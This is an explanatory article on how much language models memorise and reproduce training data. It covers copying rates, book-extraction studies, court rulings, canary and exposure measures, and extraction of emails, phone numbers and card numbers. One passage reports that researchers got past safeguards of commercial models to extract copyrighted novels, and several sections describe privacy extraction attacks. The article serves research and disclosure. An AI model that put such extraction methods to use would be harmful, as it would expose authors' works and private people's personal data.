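The 2025 plagiarism task included 18,939 pairs of papers in which a language model had reworded parts of one paper without taking anything from the other. The organisers added these pairs to discourage entrants from simply looking for AI-written text, since researchers may use AI legitimately. Two of the organisers' embedding baselines flagged these reworded paragraphs more often than plagiarised ones, one of them about twice as often.

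A student who writes an essay and has a chat model polish the sentences may therefore trigger an AI detector without having plagiarised anyone. Conversely, a detector might correctly classify the copied eel paragraph as human writing, because a journalist wrote it.

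## How much do language models copy?

How often a model copies depends on its input. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave three base models different kinds of text to continue. When the models continued everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of the outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens (about 37 words) from the training data. When they continued the opening of a training document, 9.0% to 13.6% did. A low copying rate in ordinary use therefore doesn't show that a model has memorised little.

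### Copying in ordinary use

DeepMind ran an early large test on a chatbot built from Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had another copy of Gopher write 500,000 questions that might start a casual conversation. They then searched the training data for any 13 consecutive words from the chatbot's replies and found matches for 1,709 replies, or 0.34%. In 821 cases the matching words occurred only once in the training data, so repetition can't explain all of the copying.

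Not all of these replies were plagiarism. In 106 cases the chatbot had been asked for a quotation, and in 393 it put the copied words in quotation marks. But it also presented other people's words as its own. When it was asked which books had influenced it, it gave a list of favourites from somebody's blog.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues tested chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as tutorials, letters and film reviews. They measured the share of each response made up of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. The average was between 7% and 15%, depending on the model, and the rates were similar in two collections of real conversations with older chatbots.

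Fifty characters is only eight or ten words, and many of the matches were stock phrases. Only about 2.5% of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. In one of the longest matches, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. Most of the others contained computer code.

Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles had the most, at over 27%. Shared facts probably explain part of the difference between types of writing. But when the models wrote news stories about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before their training cutoff as for later ones. Common journalistic phrases would have raised both rates, so memorisation probably accounts for much of the difference between them.

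People copied less than the models on most tasks. The exception was film reviews, where people's writing had an average overlap of more than 7%, although at least half of their reviews had none. Aerni and colleagues checked the 135 reviews that overlapped most and found that 101 were copies of older reviews on the same website. A few people had copied whole reviews, while the models more often reproduced short pieces.

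Newer models also copy little when they write fiction. *StoryScope* (2026) compared 50,672 stories by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with the human stories the researchers had derived the prompts from. After allowing for chance matches between unrelated stories, 0.7% shared at least 13 consecutive words with the corresponding human story. The rate ranged from 0.43% for Kimi K2.5 to 1.17% for Gemini 3 Flash. Between 0.07% and 0.32% of stories had longer near-verbatim overlap.

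These rates look similar to the 0.34% from 2022, but they can't show whether models now copy more or less than they did, because the two tests measured different things. DeepMind searched all of the training data, while the newer test compared each story with a single source and would have missed a passage from any other book. However, a prompt based on a particular story is more likely to make a model reproduce that story than a casual question is.

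Results for academic writing are similar. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of published papers and had them write the rest. The GPT models, including GPT-6-sol, didn't reproduce the wording of papers from 2019, even though those papers were probably in their training data.

Barmina and colleagues tested three models whose training data is public, so they could check 200,000 outputs against all of it. When prompted with everyday sentences, the models sometimes produced Bible passages or reading-comprehension exercises. Prompts closer to the training data, such as a sentence from an academic article, raised the rate of long matches to between 1.4% and 2.8%, often because the model then produced a standard licence notice.

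With no prompt, the rate ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%. Olmo 3 had the highest rate, but 72 of the 100 matches that the researchers inspected for it were coding exercises or other code, which few people would call plagiarism. The results may not apply to chat models, because further training can change how readily a model reproduces text. *Mimir* (2026) applied the same method to a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters and found only two matches of 50 tokens or more under ordinary prompts.

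### When a match shows memorisation

A model can also produce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, because the sentence is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave Olmo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages that it had trained on and of comparable passages that it hadn't. It reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had seen and 1.84% of those it hadn't. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at this length was therefore due to predictable text.

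At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.02%, so chance explained almost none of the matches. The 13 words in DeepMind's test are roughly 17 tokens, which is between these lengths, so some of its 1,709 matches may be coincidences, including some of the passages that occurred only once.

Whether a model reproduced a sentence from its training data or arrived at it by chance matters less for plagiarism than for memorisation. An uncredited sentence matches somebody's work either way, although a reader would hardly blame anyone for a predictable sentence of 13 words. The distinction is essential to a claim that the weights contain a copy of a book.

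### Copying whole books on request

Some models do contain copies of whole books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models that anyone can download and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. For overlapping passages throughout each book, they calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens:

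$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} P(w_t \mid \text{the text before } w_t)$$

The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% reaches only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, for a whole 50-token passage. To check the threshold, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to it.

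The table shows how much of two novels the extracted passages covered at two stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Novel | Covered at p of 1% or more | Covered at p of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
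| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most models had memorised little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel and George Orwell's *1984*, and the researchers got it to write out the Harry Potter novel almost word for word. The model's average extraction rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%. A developer and Orwell's publisher could therefore use results from the same model to support opposite claims about whether memorisation is rare.

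Commercial chat models have safeguards that downloadable base models lack. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to extract 13 books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them. Their score counted only near-verbatim blocks with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book.

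When asked to continue the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of it and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, although a copyright filter stopped some early Gemini runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%, but only after researchers bypassed their safeguards.

Most of the experiments recovered 10% of the book or less, even though the selection favored books likely to be memorized. The published figures are also mainly from the most successful run for each model and book. However, a small percentage of a novel can be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 comes to about 3,200 words, and the longest block from Gemini was 9,070 words. The settings differed between models, so the scores can't be used to rank the models by risk.

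The researchers told the companies about the method in September 2025 and found three months later that it still worked on some of the systems. By then Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product. The figures are for 2025 models and can't show how much those available in late 2026 would reproduce, since the models and the filters around them have changed.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85% to 90% of some copyrighted books after further training on other books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measure behind this figure is invalid. The measure counts every match of five or more words and adds up the matches from 100 attempts at each passage. The prompts also summarised the passages, so a model could have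 put together a short matching phrase from words in the summary.

In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, measured coverage was 20% to 51% even though no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words. The paper's control experiment is also hard to reconcile with its claims, because GPT-4o with further training on invented stories still "covered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the paper treats as almost no extraction.

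Cooper helped develop competing measures, but the objection seems right for the headline figure. It doesn't apply to the longest matches in the same paper, which are about 460 words long and can hardly be coincidences. The dispute matters in practice because people preparing copyright lawsuits have told Cooper they want to cite the paper.

### Borrowed ideas

None of these tests can detect borrowed ideas, but experts who know the earlier work sometimes can.

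Research proposals are a good test of copying because they are supposed to contain new ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues had more than 100 language-processing researchers write or review proposals, and the reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi suspected that reviewers were overlooking the sources of such ideas. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), they asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-generated research documents for plagiarism instead of rating their novelty.

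The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) paraphrased the method of an earlier paper step by step or borrowed substantially from existing work. None credited the source. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm the matches, which makes it less likely that an expert had mistaken a shared topic for a shared idea. Automated plagiarism detectors did badly on such cases.

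The 24% comes from only 50 documents, so the statistical uncertainty alone runs from about 14% to 37%. All the documents came from one field and from AI systems that are now old. Asking experts to look for plagiarism makes them better at finding a source, but may also make them quicker to see a match. Human researchers also reinvent and borrow methods, so showing that models do this more often would require the same experts to judge human proposals in the same way.

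The study also can't show whether the models had memorised the earlier papers or arrived at the same methods independently. Either way, the idea isn't new, and the earlier authors deserve credit if a researcher publishes the proposal. The two studies are compatible, since an idea can seem new to a reviewer who hasn't read the earlier paper.

### What courts have made of memorisation

Courts have asked for different kinds of evidence, partly because copyright law differs between countries and partly because the plaintiffs made different claims.

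In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for musicians sued over the lyrics of nine songs. Its evidence was that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in answer to short, plain requests. In November 2025 the Munich regional court ruled that the lyrics memorised in the model and those in its output were both infringing copies. It held OpenAI responsible rather than the users. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

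The same court applied this reasoning to music in July 2026, when GEMA won a case against Suno, a company whose software generates songs. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno has to pay damages. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that the court treated the model as containing copies because the songs could be extracted from it, and that the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music in an altered and slightly inaccurate form. A London court had taken the opposite view in a case brought by Getty Images, ruling in November 2025 that an image model wasn't an infringing copy of its training pictures.

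The American cases have depended on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that the company's models had retained copies of the authors' books, but he still ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use. The authors hadn't claimed that Claude gave infringing text to its users, and he indicated that the case would have been different with evidence that it had.

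Alsup did rule against Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated books. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and he gave the deal preliminary approval in September 2025. The payment was for the pirated books, so it doesn't resolve whether a model that has memorised a book infringes copyright.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in the same week of June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria wanted evidence of harm to the market for the plaintiffs' books. Expert testing had got Llama to reproduce no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books, even with prompts designed to extract their text. Chhabria thought AI-written books might still harm authors by flooding the market, but found that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of this. He ruled for Meta on training, but a separate claim that it had distributed pirated books went ahead.

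The result fits the low figures for *Sandman Slim* in the table. J. K. Rowling, who wasn't a plaintiff, would have had much stronger evidence of memorisation against the same company. Cooper and colleagues note that such differences make it harder for authors to sue as a group, because a court may have to examine each book separately. The differences also make it harder for developers to argue that models learn only general patterns.

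*The New York Times v. OpenAI* may provide better evidence of how much ChatGPT copies in ordinary use than the copied articles in the newspaper's complaint. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed. In January 2026 he upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which the newspaper's experts can search for copied articles. The magistrate judge who issued the order had reasoned that even conversations without copying could be relevant to the fair-use defence. As of January 2026, the court had not decided whether OpenAI's copying was fair use.

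## How is memorised personal data measured?

Tests for copied books look for passages of 50 tokens or more, so they can miss a leaked phone number, which has only ten digits. A short match is also weak evidence of memorisation, because a model that has learned what phone numbers look like will sometimes write a real one by accident.

Some researchers plant an invented secret in the training data and then check how well the model has memorised it. Others collect the personal data in a model's output and compare it with the training data.

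### Which strings do models memorise?

A model is much more likely to memorise a string that occurs many times in its training data. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured this with emails from Enron, a US energy company whose internal messages became public after its collapse. They collected 315,000 outputs from seven base models trained on these emails, and searched the outputs for 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the emails. The table gives the share that appeared in the outputs at least once.

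| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

The rate hardly changes for the first few repetitions and then climbs steeply. A number can reach the last row partly through email signatures, because every reply that quotes a message repeats its signature. Barmina and colleagues found a similar jump for longer passages. One of their models correctly continued 0.9% of the passages that occurred once in its training data and 48.5% of those that occurred at least ten times, though the second group had only 26 passages.

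Larger models memorise more. Four of the models that Makhlouf and colleagues tested belong to the Pythia family and were trained on the same data in the same order. The one with 160 million weights produced an average of 6 real email addresses per 5,000 prompts, while the one with 1.4 billion produced 263.

The length of the preceding text affects how much a model reproduces, because a longer passage narrows down which document the model should continue. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests a model that fills gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. The model reproduced 0.11% of training passages exactly when given the previous 30 tokens, and 0.38% when given 70. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) cites earlier work in which extraction grew roughly with the logarithm of model size, repetition and the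 length of the preceding text, which means that each doubling of one of these adds about the same amount.

Training order also affects how well a model remembers text, because models partly forget. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, placed a random string at a fixed point in the training data and tracked how strongly the model had memorised it. Memorisation spiked just after the model trained on the string, then fell until the next pass through the data. Text that comes late in training therefore tends to be remembered better. However, developers often make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of training, which can cancel or even reverse this effect.

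### Three definitions

Researchers use several definitions of memorisation, which differ mainly in what the tester has to know and how often the string occurs:

- **Discoverable memorisation** means that the model continues correctly when a tester gives it the text that precedes a string in the training data.
- **Extractable memorisation** means that someone can find a prompt that makes the model output the string, even without access to the training data.
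- **k-eidetic memorisation** means that a string is extractable and occurs in at most k training documents. ("Eidetic" is the psychological term for photographic memory.)

In symbols, if X is the set of training documents, an extractable string s is k-eidetic when

$$|\{x \in X : s \text{ occurs in } x\}| \le k$$

Memorisation is worse for privacy when k is small. A model that has memorised a slogan from a million web pages exposes nobody, but the contact details that GPT-2 output appeared on only six pages. If each page was one training document, those details were 6-eidetic.

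A test for discoverable memorisation can overstate the danger from strangers, who usually don't have the document that contains the secret. It can also understate the danger, because it tries only one prompt for each string and another prompt might have worked.

The definition of extractable memorisation has a different weakness. If testers can use any prompt, they can paste in a phone number, ask the model to repeat it and call the result extraction. Cooper and colleagues tried this on the chat version of Olmo 2 with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in the training data. The model repeated both kinds equally often, so its success with the training passages is not evidence of memorisation.

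They propose a stricter definition with two conditions. The model must give the string a higher probability than it gives to comparable text outside its training data, and a realistic number of attempts must be almost certain to produce it. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A string with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly appear in 100,000 attempts. If the probability is 10⁻²¹, about 3 × 10²¹ attempts are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

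The two conditions can give very different results. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B met the first condition for 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book could be extracted within 100,000 attempts per passage. Similarly, a model's weights can contain a phone number that nobody could realistically extract by sampling.

### Exposure

Carlini and colleagues wanted to detect partial memorisation before a model outputs a secret, so they measured how much the model helps someone guess the secret.

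Suppose that the training data contain a random nine-digit number. There are a billion candidates, so someone without the model needs about half a billion guesses on average. Someone with the model can rank the candidates from most to least probable and try them in that order. The number of guesses is then the rank of the true number. If |R| is the number of candidates, the model reduces the work by a factor of

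$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,|R|}{\text{rank}}$$

Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives log₂|R| − log₂(rank) − 1. Carlini and colleagues drop the constant 1 for convenience, which leaves

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

For a nine-digit number, log₂ of a billion is about 29.9, so the possible values run from 0 to 29.9:

| Rank of the true number | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
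| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

A number that was not in the training data typically has an exposure of about 1, since it typically ranks near the middle of the candidates. The model might never output a number ranked 1,000th, but someone guessing in rank order would find it in a thousand guesses instead of half a billion.

The maximum score depends on the format. A four-digit code can't score above 13.3, so a perfectly memorised code gets a lower score than a nine-digit number at rank 1,000. Carlini and colleagues regard this as sensible, because anyone can try all the four-digit codes, but it means scores for different formats aren't comparable.

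High exposure doesn't mean the model will output the secret. In one experiment, the planted number ranked first among a billion candidates and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. But the number began with 2, and the model's most probable first digit was 0, so picking the most probable digit at each step would have produced a different number.

Scoring a billion candidates takes a lot of computing, so testers usually estimate the secret's rank from a random sample. If one candidate in a thousand is at least as probable as the secret, the exposure is about 10. Sampling fails for well-memorised secrets, because even a million samples may include no candidate that is as probable. Carlini and colleagues then fit a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolate. The estimate can exceed the theoretical maximum, but its size still shows whether the secret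 is slightly or far more probable than the other candidates.

### A canary test from insertion to report

A canary is a random string that a developer puts into the training data on purpose. Because it is random, a model can't work it out from anything else, and because it is invented, nobody is harmed if the model reveals it. The test has five steps:

1. The developer chooses a format, such as a sentence with a gap for nine digits, and fills the gap at random.
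2. The developer adds several canaries to the training data, some once and others tens, hundreds or thousands of times.
3. The model trains on this data with exactly the same settings as the real model.
4. The developer calculates the exposure of each canary, using strings of the same format that weren't in the data as the other candidates.
5. The report plots exposure against the number of insertions.

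The best-known result comes from Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Its model learned from the private emails of millions of users, so a completion could have shown one user's secret to another. Carlini and colleagues used canaries of five or seven words, with random words between a known first two and last two. They inserted these canaries into the training data between 1 and 10,000 times and trained the model on a billion word sequences.

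Canaries that occurred only once had negligible exposure. Those inserted 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10, which put them in roughly the top thousandth of the candidates. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, for example, there would be eight trillion possible three-word phrases, and almost eight billion of them would rank at or above a canary with an exposure of 10. The researchers' extraction methods couldn't recover the canaries.

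Memorisation was much worse with smaller data sets. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorised a canary after four insertions. In another experiment, the researchers added a single sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news. The model had only about 600,000 weights, but it completed the number when given the first two to four digits.

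The test is useful for choosing between training methods. Two versions of the same model reached almost the same accuracy, but one had memorised a canary well enough after nine insertions for the researchers to extract it. Exposure also rose well before the models began to overfit, so stopping training early did not prevent memorisation.

The Smart Compose result is old and doesn't carry over to current chat models. They are far larger, and larger models memorise more.

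### Canaries in fine-tuning

In October 2026, a group at OpenAI used canaries to study fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a canary test's result can depend heavily on how the tester builds the canary.

In this kind of training, each example has an input and a target reply, and the model learns to predict only the reply. The researchers took customer messages to a bank and added invented names and four-digit codes to some of them. The target reply always contained the code, while the input either showed it or had it blacked out. After training GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, they blacked out the code everywhere and measured exposure, which has a maximum of 13.3 here.

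When the input had included the code, the median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions. The model had learned to copy the code from the message, and it copied a new code every time the researchers put one there. When the input had not included the code, the model could produce the right one only by memorising which customer it belonged to, and the median exposure reached the maximum by 16 repetitions.

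Two companies could therefore train on the same phone numbers equally often but face different risks. One fine-tunes a model to summarise letters that contain the numbers. The other fine-tunes a model on its staff's replies to customers, each ending with the employee's direct line. The second model is far more likely to memorise the numbers, because they don't appear in the customers' messages.

A canary's position also mattered, but its effect depended on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the weights. The table shows the median exposure of canaries that occurred eight times.

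| Position in training | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

Canaries also affected one another's exposure. Those that occurred four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary in the data occurred four times, but 13.29 when others occurred more often. If a data set also contains frequently repeated secrets, a developer who plants a few rare canaries and finds no sign of them could be wrong to conclude that rare secrets are safe.

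The researchers recommend testing with the secret visible, with it hidden, and with it replaced by another secret. Their results apply to fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples, not to the much longer training of a base model.

### Telling a memorised number from an invented one

Canaries help developers, who control the training data. Anyone who examines a deployed model from outside sees only its output and has to judge whether a number in it is real.

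Software can easily find strings that look like personal data, but a match proves only the format. Makhlouf and colleagues counted both kinds for GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older base model. In an average run of 5,000 prompts it wrote 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were in the Enron emails. It also wrote 939 apparent phone numbers, of which 15 were. A tester who counted formats would have reported a leak about 60 times too large. (The true figure may be somewhat higher than 27, since the researchers didn't check for addresses from the rest of the training data.)

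A card number's last digit is a check digit that a formula calculates from the others, but passing this check doesn't show that a model has memorised someone's data. For any 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits is correct, so one random 16-digit string in ten passes. If a model invents 200 card numbers, about 20 will look valid. Payment companies also publish dummy numbers for software testing, which pass the check and belong to nobody.

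The format of US social security numbers rules out even less. The first three digits can't be 000, 666 or anything from 900 up, the middle two can't be 00, and the last four can't be 0000. That leaves

$$898 \times 99 \times 9{,}999 = 888{,}931{,}098$$

valid combinations, or almost 89% of all nine-digit numbers. The Social Security Administration has said that it has issued more than 450 million numbers and doesn't reuse them. So at least half of the valid combinations belong to somebody, living or dead. If a model writes a random number of the right form, the statement "this number exists" is about as informative as a coin toss.

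A valid number is much less likely to be a lucky guess if the model links it to the right person. A model guessing a named woman's Social Security number would have about a one in 889 million chance of being right. The odds are better for older numbers, whose first three digits depended on the state, but luck would still be a very poor explanation, so the number must have come from the training data or the context.

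A tester can instead search the training data for a phone number the model produces, and estimate how many matches would occur by chance. Chance matches can be common. For example, if all the phones in an office share their first six digits and 2,000 of the 10,000 possible endings are in use, one in five random guesses at the ending will produce a real number.

Khaderi and colleagues calculated how often matches would occur by chance for three base models trained on the Enron emails. For phone numbers, the match rate expected by chance was 4% to 7%, and the observed rate was 21% to 41%. They also excluded every item already in the model's context when it generated the reply. In their main experiment, this removed 29% to 53% of the matches, all of which would otherwise have been counted as memorisation.

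Another way to find the baseline is to run the same test on people whose data the model never trained on. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* reports this comparison for a model fine-tuned on some of the Enron emails. Given the preceding text, the model recovered 1.95% of the email addresses and 1.75% of the phone numbers in those emails. For emails outside its fine-tuning data, the figures were 0.12% and 0.05%.

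Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. Suppose a tester takes 999 emails that were not in the model's training data, scores each by the probability the model assigns to it, and uses the tenth-highest score as the cut-off. Another email of the same kind from outside the training data has at most a 1% chance of scoring above the cut-off. An email that scores above it is probably in the training data, and the model has probably memorised it.

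The comparison requires emails that the Pythia models hadn't seen. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses emails from a collection made for testing spam filters. Many contained complete news articles, which were probably in the training data through other websites, so the researchers removed those emails and kept 2,000. Leaving them in would have raised the baseline and hidden some of the real memorisation.

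### The dispute over cues

If a prompt names a person and the model replies with an address of the form firstname.lastname at Gmail, it may have guessed. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such cues explain most of the leakage in earlier studies. They measure a cue by how much of the answer is already in the prompt:

$$\text{cue} = \frac{\text{longest run of characters shared by prompt and answer}}{\text{length of the answer}}$$

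If the prompt contains a ten-digit fax number and the phone number differs from it only in the last digit, the cue is 0.9.

One study tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion weights, on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, all taken from the models' public training data. When given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model correctly completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average cue score was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. It got almost no email addresses right when the cue score was below 0.5. Many of the phone numbers it got right followed a fax number or a neighbouring extension.

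The models did even worse when a prompt gave only details about the person, such as a name. At most 0.06% of these prompts produced the right email address, and about 80% of those addresses were at Gmail. The few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and in each case the digits were also part of the email address.

The best evidence for the argument is a comparison with data outside the training set. Stronger cues made an answer more probable by almost the same amount whether or not the model had trained on it. Memorisation can't explain a correct answer about somebody who doesn't appear in the training data.

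Other studies from the same year found memorisation that cues can't easily explain. Makhlouf and colleagues gave some models a blank email header, with no name, address or digit in it. GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, wrote an average of 374 real email addresses and 76 real phone numbers in 5,000 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that some of the addresses may come from the company's standard pattern, but phone numbers can't be worked out from names. The recovery rate was also almost 20 times as high for the phone numbers that were most frequent in the training data. This is even harder to explain by guessing, because guesses should be about as accurate for a number that occurred once as for one that occurred 50 times.

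Khaderi and colleagues found match rates several times higher than chance, which supports the same conclusion. They had already excluded anything in the model's context, so the matches were not exact copies from the prompt, though the model could still have guessed them from a similar number.

The results probably differ mainly because the data differ. Office emails repeat the same signatures dozens of times, while the contact details in a broad collection of web pages may appear only once or twice. When details appeared that rarely, Makhlouf and colleagues also recovered very little. Luo and colleagues tested only three base models and did not test fine-tuning, so their findings don't show how much other models memorise.

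Their method can also miss real memorisation. For example, an email address may start with the person's name and end with a small firm's domain, which nobody could guess. The name makes the cue strong, so a strict limit on cue strength excludes the case, although the model must have memorised the domain. It would be better to keep such cases and compare them with equally strong cues about people outside the training data.

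When asked in general terms for email addresses or phone numbers, without any cue, the largest model produced 140 addresses and 2,074 phone numbers that Luo and colleagues counted as real. They call this negligible because it was about 0.3% of what the model generated and many of the addresses were general ones, such as a company's information desk. The share is low, but it does not measure the harm to the people whose phone numbers appeared. Some of those numbers may be coincidental matches, and comparison with a chance baseline could settle this.

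Luo and colleagues are right that many published counts exaggerate memorisation. The people concerned may still be at risk, because a correct guess at someone's private address discloses it just as a memorised one does.

### What laboratories report

Google has published tests of discoverable memorisation for several of its models. The developers take a large sample of passages from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens of each and check whether it continues with the next 50. They count a continuation as exactly memorised if every token matches and as approximately memorised if it differs by no more than about 10%. An automatic detector then searches the memorised output for personal data.

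The reported amounts have been small from the start. In *Gemma* (2024), the report on its first family of open models, Google found some possibly personal data in the memorised output but no sensitive data. For the next generation, *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a rate of 0.00026%, or about one in 385,000, for less serious kinds of personal data, and no data of the most serious kinds. The detector found no personal data in the memorised output of the models in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

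The most recent of these reports, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), describes how Google filtered certain personal information out of the data used to train the base models and out of the example conversations used in later training. It appears to give no memorisation rate, which would show how much remained after filtering.

Other developers have used canaries, which are planted strings. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the report on PaLM 2, an earlier Google model, included a test of whether the model could reproduce them.

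The meaning of a zero result depends on the sample size. If a tester examines 1,000 memorised passages and finds no personal data, the true share of memorised passages containing personal data could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

Google notes that its detector probably overestimates the amount of personal data because its broad rules flag anything that might qualify. But Google runs the detector only on long passages that the model has reproduced, so it misses a real phone number in a newly written sentence.

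## Which personal data have been extracted from models?

Researchers have repeatedly extracted real names, email addresses, phone numbers and social media handles from language models. Verified card and social security numbers are much rarer, and the clearest examples come from models far smaller than any chat model.

### Card numbers in the Enron emails (2019)

Canary tests use invented secrets. To check that models also memorise real ones, Carlini and colleagues used the Enron emails, in which some employees had sent card numbers and social security numbers. They removed attachments, quoted replies and mass mailings, then trained a separate small model on the remaining text from each employee who had sent at least one such secret. Each employee's text came to only 1.7 to 5.6 megabytes.

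The researchers list four card numbers and six social security numbers from six employees. By searching for the number to which each model assigned the highest probability, they extracted two of the card numbers and one social security number within a few hours. Some of the others were partly memorised. One card number that they didn't extract had an exposure of 36 bits, which narrows ten quadrillion possible numbers down to about 150,000.

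These models were each trained on one person's mailbox and were not chat models. A mailbox contains very little text, so a single number makes up a much larger share of the training data than it would in a web crawl. The researchers also ran the search on their own machines, using the model's probability for every character, and they note that attacking a remote system would take longer.

### Contact details in GPT-2 (2021)

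In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2, a base model trained on the open web, write 600,000 passages. They ranked the passages by signs of memorisation and picked 1,800 to check by hand. Web searches and a comparison with OpenAI's training data confirmed that 604 of these contained memorised text.

Most of this was harmless, such as news, software licences and error logs. But 46 passages named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. (A passage could count in both groups.) One of the individuals was the man whose work address, phone and fax numbers appeared on six web pages. The researchers got his permission to use the example before they published.

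All of this data had already been public on the web, but GPT-2 could still reproduce some of it after it had disappeared from the original pages. Getting a page taken down may therefore not stop a model already trained on that page from reproducing the contents.

Models can also output memorised text when nobody is trying to extract it. OpenAI had published 1,000 sample outputs from GPT-3, a later model, and the researchers found memorised training text in at least one of them.

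### Lee Luda (2021)

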